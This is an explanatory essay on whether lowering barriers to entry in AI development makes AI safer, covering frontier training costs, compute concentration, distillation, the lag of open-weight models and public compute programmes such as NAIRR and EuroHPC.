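# Lowering barriers to entry in AI development as a safety goal

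## What does lowering barriers to entry mean, and why might it make AI safer?

A barrier to entry is a cost or restriction that new developers face and established developers have already met or do not face. For AI developers, the main ones are the price of computing power, the work of assembling training data, and a few big companies' control over existing models and the products people use them through. Governments, companies and research groups can lower these barriers by paying for computing power, publishing datasets, or releasing models for others to build on. The usual aims are innovation and lower prices, but some people also think AI would be safer if more developers could build it.

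In *Equitable Access, Control & Fair Competition*, participants in the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) recommended lowering barriers for new entrants to keep power from concentrating in firms that may not adequately recognise the risks of what they build. The safety argument reappeared in July 2026 in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories asked US policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

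People who call wider access a safety measure may mean that it helps safety research, that it produces safer products, or that it makes the industry as a whole safer. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a university group may discover a flaw that no company repairs, or a new firm's safer chatbot may push rivals to rush their own products.

### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when it is released. The standard rises as better models come out, so a newcomer who matches last year's best model has not reached the frontier.

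Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. Developers measure it in chip-hours or in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for thirty days use 720,000 chip-hours, or about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, though its training data may stay secret. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the stricter label "open source" also covers components such as code, training data and documentation, under terms that let people use and change the model for any purpose, though experts still disagree about which components a developer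 must publish to use that label. An open dataset is training data that its owners publish for others to inspect and reuse under stated terms.

An entrant is a developer new to a market, so the term excludes small developers that are already established and includes newcomers with a billion dollars. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) calls a market contestable when firms can enter and leave it fairly easily. In such a market, the prospect of a new rival may change how established firms behave, even before anyone enters.

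### Four kinds of entry

Training a frontier model is the most demanding way for a newcomer to enter AI development. The developer must first pre-train the model, which means having it learn patterns from a very large body of data. This stage uses the most compute, and few companies can afford it. The developer must then refine the model and find customers. Corrigan identifies four chokepoints where established companies can hold others back, and a new frontier developer can run into all four: computing power, data, access to existing models, and product distribution.

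Training a smaller model from scratch involves the same steps as training a larger one but takes far fewer FLOP. The developer still chooses the data and the design, so they can leave out hazardous material or try an unusual method. Open datasets and public compute are most useful here. Public compute is computing power that a government pays for or arranges and allots to researchers or firms.

Many newcomers adapt someone else's model instead of pre-training their own. They either fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further on a smaller body of data) or build a product on a closed model that they reach through an API, an interface that returns answers without revealing the weights. This takes much less compute, but the newcomer inherits whatever faults the original developer left in. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed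 models reached through an API come with some safety mechanisms, such as content filters, while developers who use open models must often find and fit their own. The tools available to them duplicate one another and frequently do not work together.

The last kind of entrant, such as a university group or an independent tester, studies models without selling any, so it adds no competitor to the market. These groups need access to models, and the depth of that access affects what they can study. Some standard measures of a safety filter's accuracy require the probabilities behind its verdicts, which some commercial APIs do not supply, as François and colleagues note. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that API access is not enough for research on a model's inner workings, on fine-tuning or on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and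 that a safety group must therefore develop models itself. Open weights also allow much of that work, but only on models whose developers choose to release them.

A policy can therefore lower some barriers without lowering others. Releasing a model's weights, for example, helps researchers and people who adapt existing models, but it does little for a firm that lacks the chips to pre-train a competing model.

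### The case for entry

The claim that more people will find and fix more faults comes from open-source software. The signatories of Microsoft's letter expect many teams to find and repair weaknesses in a model once they can examine it. François and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of more than 45 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024, add that outsiders can devise their own remedies and can judge harm by the standards of more than one culture. They also acknowledge that safety tests are scarce for many languages and for models that handle images or sound. Finding and fixing need separate evidence. For finding, it would help to know how many serious faults outsiders caught that the developer had missed, and whether they needed the weights to do it. For fixing, the test is how soon a repaired version replaces the faulty one in use, since old copies of an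 open-weight model keep running on other people's machines.

Entrants may also try safer designs that established firms neglect. Corrigan reviews research suggesting that large firms spend more on research but lean towards incremental improvements, while smaller firms have more reason to disrupt. His example is AT&T, which held a telephone monopoly and invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but kept both off the market for fear of harming its business. A 1956 antitrust settlement opened more than 7,800 of the company's patents to others, and economists credit it with a 15 per cent rise in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications. Corrigan also cites a finding that competition raises innovation only up to a point, beyond which more competition reduces it. This evidence all concerns innovation in general. Testing whether the argument applies to safety would involve tracing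 where important safety techniques originated, allowing for the resources each developer had, and checking whether anyone used them.

A third argument is that if buyers can leave an unsafe supplier for a safer one, suppliers have a reason to improve. Microsoft's letter says that open weights let organisations evaluate models for themselves and avoid depending on a single provider. The argument holds only if buyers can tell which product is safer and care enough to pay for it. They have little reason to care when the harm falls on somebody else, a problem the SCAI participants raise when they mention uses that greatly benefit individuals but end in collective harm. Comparing sales before and after safety results are published would help show whether buyers act on them, particularly where the safer product costs more or does less.

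The next claim is that no single company's error or decision should determine what happens to everyone. On the technical side, Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same blind spots. Researchers can test for this by giving many models the same difficult inputs and checking whether they fail on the same ones. Counting companies isn't enough, because twenty firms that adapt one base model may share its faults. The political concern is who decides what AI may do and who may use it. That depends on how many suppliers could replace the largest one if it withdrew a service or changed its rules, and whether those suppliers rely on it for compute.

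Finally, a safety-minded entrant might set a standard that others copy. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that research alone was not enough, and that it was also important to build an organisation that could quickly put new safety methods into real systems. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. To show that such an example works, one would need evidence that rivals adopted the practice because of the entrant, not just after it, and gave something up to do so. The entrant would also have to keep to the practice under pressure.

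### The case against

A race is competition in which finishing first brings a large reward, so each developer gains from moving fast. Critics of wider entry fear that every additional competitor makes the others rush and take fewer precautions. Anthropic, itself an entrant, warned in the same 2023 document that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. Economists have modelled the effect, but their results depend on their assumptions. To test for it in practice, one would compare how long developers test a model before release, and their safety spending (the money, staff or compute they devote to making a system less likely to cause harm), before and after a serious rival appears.

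More developers also means more places where an accident can start. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.9 per cent. With twenty, it is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18 per cent. For twenty developers to be as safe collectively as five, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.25 per cent. They might manage this if competition made them more careful or if each handled a smaller share of the work. Researchers could check by measuring each developer's accident rate, adjusted for how capable and how heavily used its systems are.

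The two sides have argued most directly about misuse. Within days of the open letter, Anthropic published a statement on open-weight models by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in reply. He accepted that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. But he wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to such models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. The letter's signatories had argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to favour attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. He wants tests before release to settle the matter. The useful measure is marginal risk, the extra danger a release creates beyond what existing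 models and other technologies already pose. The misuse objection applies more to some proposals than to others, because a government can subsidise a startup's compute without anyone publishing weights.

The remaining worry is oversight, because a regulator can inspect five companies more easily than five hundred. The signatories of Microsoft's letter also concede that modified versions of an open-weight model are difficult to trace or reverse. Amodei proposes testing only sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, which would exempt most small developers. Whether that works depends on how many developers a regulator can inspect and how often it can identify who is responsible for a model already in use.

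Companies on both sides of the dispute have commercial interests in it. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that developers of closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. The letter's signatories include OpenAI, as well as Nvidia, which sells chips, and Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power.

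### Two companies founded in the name of safety

OpenAI grew out of opposition to leaving AI to one company. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles this exchange and others from court exhibits and OpenAI's own releases. A month later Altman said a distributed future seemed safest. Greg Brockman, another founder, gave the reasoning in March 2016. He said that many agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers.

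The public version came on 11 December 2015, when OpenAI (2015) presented itself as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. It also hoped to become a leading institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest, which is closer to the idea of one exemplary entrant than of many equal ones. OpenAI's page now says AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as possible", but the copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on the day of the announcement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, says "as is possible safely".

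In private, the founders had already allowed for limits on openness. A November 2015 email, which OpenAI later published, describes Altman's plan for a bylaw that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, accepted that if unsafe AI were easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI.

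OpenAI was also a large entrant. The *OpenAI Email Archives* show Musk insisting on a $1 billion funding commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. When the founders heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was preparing counter-offers for their staff, they raised each founding member's salary by $100,000. By September 2016 they were discussing draft terms for Microsoft to supply $60 million of compute for $10 million.

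Anthropic's founders gave a different reason. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021, and its early team included people who had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million of funding that May, it promised research on making large models more reliable and easier to interpret. Two years later, it gave a fuller justification: the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers must see how those methods change as models grow. It concluded that someone who cared about safety had to work at the frontier. This argument would hold even if Anthropic were the only developer of its kind. The company acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the choice a balancing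 act.

When Musk launched another AI company, xAI, in July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that nobody should want a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". He had given much the same reason for founding OpenAI, which by then was one of the companies ahead of xAI.

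## What does it cost to develop a leading model, and can smaller developers keep up?

The $1 billion that Elon Musk wanted for OpenAI in 2015 would now pay for roughly one training run of the largest known size. Estimating training costs takes some care, because developers rarely publish them and the chips they buy outlast any single model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates the costs of 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it was released. Most of the team belonged to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the resources going into AI.

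### How to price a training run

Cottier and colleagues charge a model only for the value its chips lose during training. They start with the purchase price of the chips, servers and network links, and reduce it by about 28 per cent for each year the chips have been on the market, since newer chips do the same work for less money. The hardware cost is then approximately:

value per chip at the start of training × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

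The researchers assume that hardware loses 28 per cent of its value over a year (8,760 hours), which is a continuous rate of decline of 0.32. If a developer trains a model for 90 days on a cluster worth $100 million, the hardware cost of that model is about $8 million. The researchers then add the cost of electricity, which they estimate by multiplying the chip-hours by each chip's power draw and the price of power, with an allowance for cooling.

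This method puts the cost of training at about $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Across the 41 models, the cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using public cloud rental prices instead hardly changed the growth rate but roughly doubled the estimated costs on average. Large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates, so the rental method probably overstates what they pay.

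For four models, the team also estimated the cost of experiments and staff. To get the staff cost, they multiplied the number of people credited on each model's paper by a guess at their hours and pay. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total, research staff 29 to 49 per cent, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. The estimates leave out the cost of buying training data and of the data centre building, and compliance may add further costs.

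The purchase price of hardware may matter more to a newcomer. By the same estimates, the hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the value used up in training the model. An established company can spread that purchase over many models and years of serving customers, while a new one has to raise the money, or find someone to rent it the hardware, before it has a product.

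### Has the billion-dollar run arrived?

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the cost of a training run would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023. But they quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform at most about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Training never keeps a chip fully busy, and at 40 per cent of its maximum an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful FLOP an hour. At that rate, training Grok 4 would take roughly 357 million chip-hours, or about 74 days on 200,000 chips.

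*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for recent models. At those rates, the example costs between $540 million and $1.07 billion. Rental prices have since risen by around 30 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which would raise the range to between $700 million and $1.4 billion. The estimate is just as sensitive to chip utilisation, and doubles if utilisation is 20 per cent, which is within the range that Denain and Wu consider realistic for a slightly weaker chip.

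The forecast was for depreciation and energy costs, though, and by that measure the run would cost perhaps half the rental price, or about $270 million to $540 million at the original rental rates. The trend line stood at about $300 million in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, so the largest known run was on trend or somewhat above it. More recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4's successors would have passed $1 billion in late 2025.

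Growth has been uneven, however. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* predicted that the upward trend would resume. Public data on closed models has also been scarce since early 2025. The forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2027 looks about right, or a little late, but it rests on a trend rather than on costs reported by developers.

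### Experiments cost more than the final run

Even a correct price for the final run leaves out most of what the developer spent on research compute. Before that run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic training data with models, and trains some models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total research and development (R&D) spending on compute at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For the third, OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

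| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI thus spent more than nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final runs. At that ratio, a developer with a $700 million final run would spend about $7.3 billion on R&D compute in total, including the run itself. At MiniMax's ratio, it would spend about $3.1 billion. These multiples are rough because a year's research serves several models, including some that don't exist yet. They are still well above the range used by Cottier and colleagues, who worked mostly from older models and assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run.

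Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. Much of MiniMax's share depends on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the share falls to about 12 per cent. So the evidence doesn't yet show that followers can skip the experiments.

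The leading companies' research bills have since grown much larger. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion.

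These costs favour the developer with the most customers. A developer pays for research once, and each further use of the model costs little, so the average cost falls as sales rise. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply everyone more cheaply than several. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier. Three years later, several companies still compete at the frontier, but most of them are very rich or have very rich suppliers.

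### Who owns the chips and who gets to use them

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI calculated these shares by converting each owner's chips into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The data omits some owners, and chips with the same peak speed can perform differently in practice, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

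Many of the companies that develop frontier models rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, Meta's AI lab about 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) about 0.6 million. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and DeepMind may well have used more than OpenAI.

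These five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, generating video, and running smaller companies' models. But frontier developers' share could grow quickly. Epoch AI's analysts calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled their capacity each year while the total tripled, they would hold about four-fifths within five years.

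Leading developers' spending has kept growing quickly so far. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, though OpenAI started from a larger base and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Owning the equipment outright would take even more money up front, since a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and fit out.

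Cloud companies allocate capacity through long contracts, which makes it hard for a newcomer to get many chips at short notice. Anthropic usually books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its bookings in 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a significantly higher price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The company's commitments for compute, equipment and data centres now total about $895 billion, with about $70 billion due within a year. A startup without revenue can't sign contracts like these, so it has to buy whatever capacity the largest customers haven't reserved, at short-term prices.

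Credit is easier to get for developers that already have substantial sales. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders supplied before the company's revenue rose sharply. Lenders were evidently willing to bet on future sales, but the company already had billions of dollars in sales when they did.

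The suppliers in these deals often invest in the developer, its competitors, or both. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent company) in Anthropic, and Nvidia in several smaller developers. They worried that such ties would let firms use their power in one market, such as chips or cloud services, to gain power in another, such as models. Competition authorities had already acknowledged that the sector needed watching, and Vipra and Korinek urged them to limit such integration and investigate pricing meant to keep newcomers out.

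Later events only partly fit that worry, because suppliers do lease capacity to rivals that can pay. Anthropic now rents computing capacity from Google and SpaceX, both of which sell models that compete with its own. In 2026 it agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, one of the data centres that xAI had built to train Grok. OpenAI, which once depended on Microsoft, has added Google and Amazon as suppliers.

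Partnership terms can change quickly, though. OpenAI used to receive 20 per cent of Microsoft's revenue from the OpenAI products that Microsoft hosts, but has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A customer as large as OpenAI can turn to another cloud provider if it dislikes an offer, but a small developer has much less bargaining power. The few companies that could supply its computing power may also be its investors and main competitors.

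### Experienced researchers

Developers also need people who know how to run the chips they buy. Cottier and colleagues counted 25 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and 284 on its GPT-4 paper. Google credited 941 on Gemini, though many of them contributed only a little. Staff costs were a similar fraction of the total for GPT-3 and GPT-4, so spending on staff grew along with spending on hardware.

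The richest companies pay researchers the most. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, but $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It estimates that the gap is about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. In 2025, Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised their lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Researchers want chips for their experiments, so a developer short of compute is also at a disadvantage in hiring.

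Startups can lower this barrier somewhat by offering shares in place of cash, provided that recruits believe the shares will be worth something. When Cottier and colleagues excluded shares from pay, staff fell to between 19 and 33 per cent of development costs. Startups can also hire people who learned the work elsewhere. Anthropic hired some of GPT-3's developers, and researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French developer. These recruits bring knowledge that their former employers paid to acquire, including which experiments failed.

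### Why following costs less than leading

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year and that better algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective. Together, these gains cut the cost of training a model to a given level of performance to about a quarter each year. At that rate, a model that cost $700 million to train would cost about $180 million a year later and $46 million the year after that. The price of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI.

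Followers also benefit from copying. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had come close to reproducing it from limited public information. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, several developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. This was partly because they could avoid dead ends and partly because they knew such a model could be built.

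Followers can also train their models on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. They send the leading model many questions and use its responses as training data. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and says that MiniMax alone collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that distillation might let a developer come close to a leading model's broad abilities with several times less compute.

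The savings from distillation are largest on narrow tasks and shrink as the distilled model gets smaller. On the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but less well elsewhere. Most developers of reasoning models still have to pay for their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

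Leading developers can defend themselves against distillation by keeping their best models private or selling them only to chosen customers. This would slow commercial rivals, but it would also shut out universities and independent testers who need those models for safety research.

Open-weight models give newcomers a starting point without any copying. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it has widened slightly since October 2025. In cyber security the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

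A lag of four months is short enough for anyone doing safety research to study the inner workings of a fairly recent model, but it also gives regulators little time to contain a dangerous capability. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expected frontier capabilities to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, including on models that run on a personal computer.

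The lag is weak evidence about whether a small company could train such a model. MiniMax and Z.ai spend well over $100 million a year on research compute to develop theirs, which is small only compared with what the American leaders spend. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they have less revenue to spend on closing the gap.

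Epoch AI's analysts doubted that followers could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. They thought distillation was the most effective method and guessed that it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. Published ideas help followers less than one might expect, because the leaders read them too. Even a follower who understands a new method the day it is released may need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders keep advancing. A shortage of compute can push small developers to invent, as DeepSeek did with several techniques that save compute, but most of the major advances in language models came from OpenAI and Google. The analysts said their evidence was limited and that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change their conclusion.

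### Will small budgets catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson think the gap will eventually close by itself, even if the leaders keep increasing their spending exponentially. Their argument rests on diminishing returns. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and past experiments suggest that the lowest achievable loss depends on training compute *C*, in FLOP, roughly as follows:

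*L* = 1,070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

More compute cannot bring a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, below 1.7. Each doubling of compute removes only about a tenth of the loss above that floor, so each further improvement of the same size takes more compute than the last.

The authors imagine two developers who each begin with $1,000, enough for about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. One spends $1,000 on a new model every year, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 annually. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the small developer's effective compute grows 3.9 times a year and the large one's 14 times. After *t* years the difference in loss is

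0.85 × (3.9<sup>−0.155*t*</sup> − 14<sup>−0.155*t*</sup>)

This difference peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By then the large developer has made most of the available improvement, while the small one can still make easy gains. After ten years the difference is about 0.09, even though the large developer is spending $340 million and the small one is still spending $1,000.

Whether a gap of 0.09 is small depends on how people use the models. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which of two models predicts better. At a gap of 0.09, the observer would need about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the difference would still show in a paragraph or two. They also converted loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that the leader's advantage rose and fell in the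 same way. The advantage lasted longer on tasks that required several correct answers in a row.

The paper's data supports its argument better for using models than for training them. The best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use have come close to matching the best at any price. For training, the paper had to use the number of weights as a crude stand-in for compute, and the gap between small models and the leaders appeared constant or growing. The paper calls this evidence inconclusive.

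The model's assumed growth rates are close to Epoch AI's figures for late 2026. The model has training costs growing by a factor of 3.6 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.4, while Epoch AI's figures are 3.5 and 1.49. Using an older estimate of how loss responds to compute would delay the peak from about three years to about ten, but convergence would still follow.

The assumption that both developers get better algorithms at the same rate and at no cost is harder to accept. Discovering those algorithms takes experiments, and the R&D accounts of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that these cost several times as much as the training runs they inform. A developer with a small budget gets much of the benefit if the leaders publish their findings or lose staff to rivals, but its effective compute grows more slowly than assumed if they keep their methods secret. Some improvements,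 such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, also help large training runs more than small ones.

The argument also assumes that both developers train their models to predict the same body of human text, which gives the models the same limit on performance. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure what happens when models learn from trial and error or from data that other models produce, since such systems may keep acquiring abilities that no human text contains. They make a similar exception for contests in which a slight advantage can decide the winner. Cyber attack and defence is such a contest, and the longer open-weight lag there is consistent with their caution, although the two lags were measured on different sets of tests.

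Leading developers may also start using their own models to speed up research. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month. A company with more money for compute can run more of these agents, and if they speed up research substantially, it will also have an advantage in developing new ideas. The two-developer model doesn't include this effect.

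If convergence happens, Gundlach and colleagues expect a limited "governance window" in which only a few organisations hold the most powerful systems. During that time, regulators could concentrate on those few, and a careful leader could develop safety procedures before everyone else had similar models. Afterwards, limits on the size of training runs would no longer stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Small developers would reach today's frontier even without a subsidy, which would mainly get them there sooner. But to keep a newcomer at the frontier as it advances, a public compute grant would have to grow as fast as the leaders' compute spending, which is increasing three- to fourfold a year.

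## How much computing power do public and shared programmes give newcomers?

Most public programmes give researchers and firms time on shared machines. In the main American programme, a single award probably provides tens of thousands of chip-hours, while xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 357 million to train. An award of that size is enough to test a model, adapt one or train a small one, but far too little to train a frontier model. The European Union is planning much larger sites, but construction hasn't started.

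### How an allocation works

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot mainly matches applicants with computing time offered by university supercomputing centres and private companies.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for applicants. They must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, though few of the machines require citizenship. Universities and non-profits of any size qualify, and companies may too. An applicant writes up to three pages on the project, the team and how many hours each experiment needs. At least two reviewers assess the proposal. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches successful proposals to machines, and sometimes grants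 more or less than requested. Applicants hear within three months and must use their allocation within a year. A separate track for beginners offers up to three months on one machine, with a decision in two weeks.

Awards are machine time, cloud credits or tokens (prepaid use of a company's model). *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives sample requests to show applicants what reviewers want. One asks for 50,000 hours on graphics chips and 25,000 hours on another type of AI chip, enough for about 200 small training runs. Another asks for $16,000 of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions on a public data site with about a million monthly users. Michael and Middelkoop criticise a request for 18,000 hours on four-chip servers because its arithmetic doesn't support the total. That request would have used all 48 A100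 chips listed for the machine for two months.

A company can apply to NAIRR, but it can't easily use it to train a private model, because grantees must make their research products openly available. Another NSF programme, ACCESS, allocates some of the same machines and has more explicit rules. Company researchers may lead a project if they agree to publish the work, but ACCESS does not support proprietary or confidential projects. A startup could probably train a model that it planned to release and then sell services built on it, but it would need computing power from another source if it wanted to keep the weights secret.

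The companies that contribute resources also influence who gets them. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer access to their models through NAIRR, so a researcher looking for faults in those models may need the developer's help. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can hide their proposals from the private partners, but they can't run a model on those machines if its weights are secret. Companies can also stop contributing. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

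### Who pays for NAIRR, and how secure is it?

According to NSF, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, with help from over 25 private partners. That month, NSF announced it was setting up an operations centre to coordinate the providers, run the web portal and train users. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner.

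NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) offered up to $35 million for the new centre over at most five years, but ruled out spending it on buying or running the hardware that research projects use. NSF's $100 million programme for regional hubs will similarly pay for coordination, technical staff and teaching in up to ten groups of universities, state governments, companies and charities, whose members are expected to supply the computing power. The $100 million is therefore a poor guide to how many chip-hours a researcher in one of those regions will get.

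NAIRR also has no permanent legal status. The pilot began under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order, but NSF kept the programme going. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* describes the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would establish NAIRR in law. Senators reintroduced it in 2026, but MeriTalk reported that the pilot still lacked permanent status in September. Such a programme is dependable enough for a university group planning a year of experiments, but not for a company planning its next three models.

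### Programmes elsewhere

The European Union has more public computing power than NAIRR and far larger plans. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, has helped set up 19 "AI factories", which offer computing time and technical support. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) reports that 13 associated centres also help startups and small firms for free. Europe's fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, was among the ten most powerful in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

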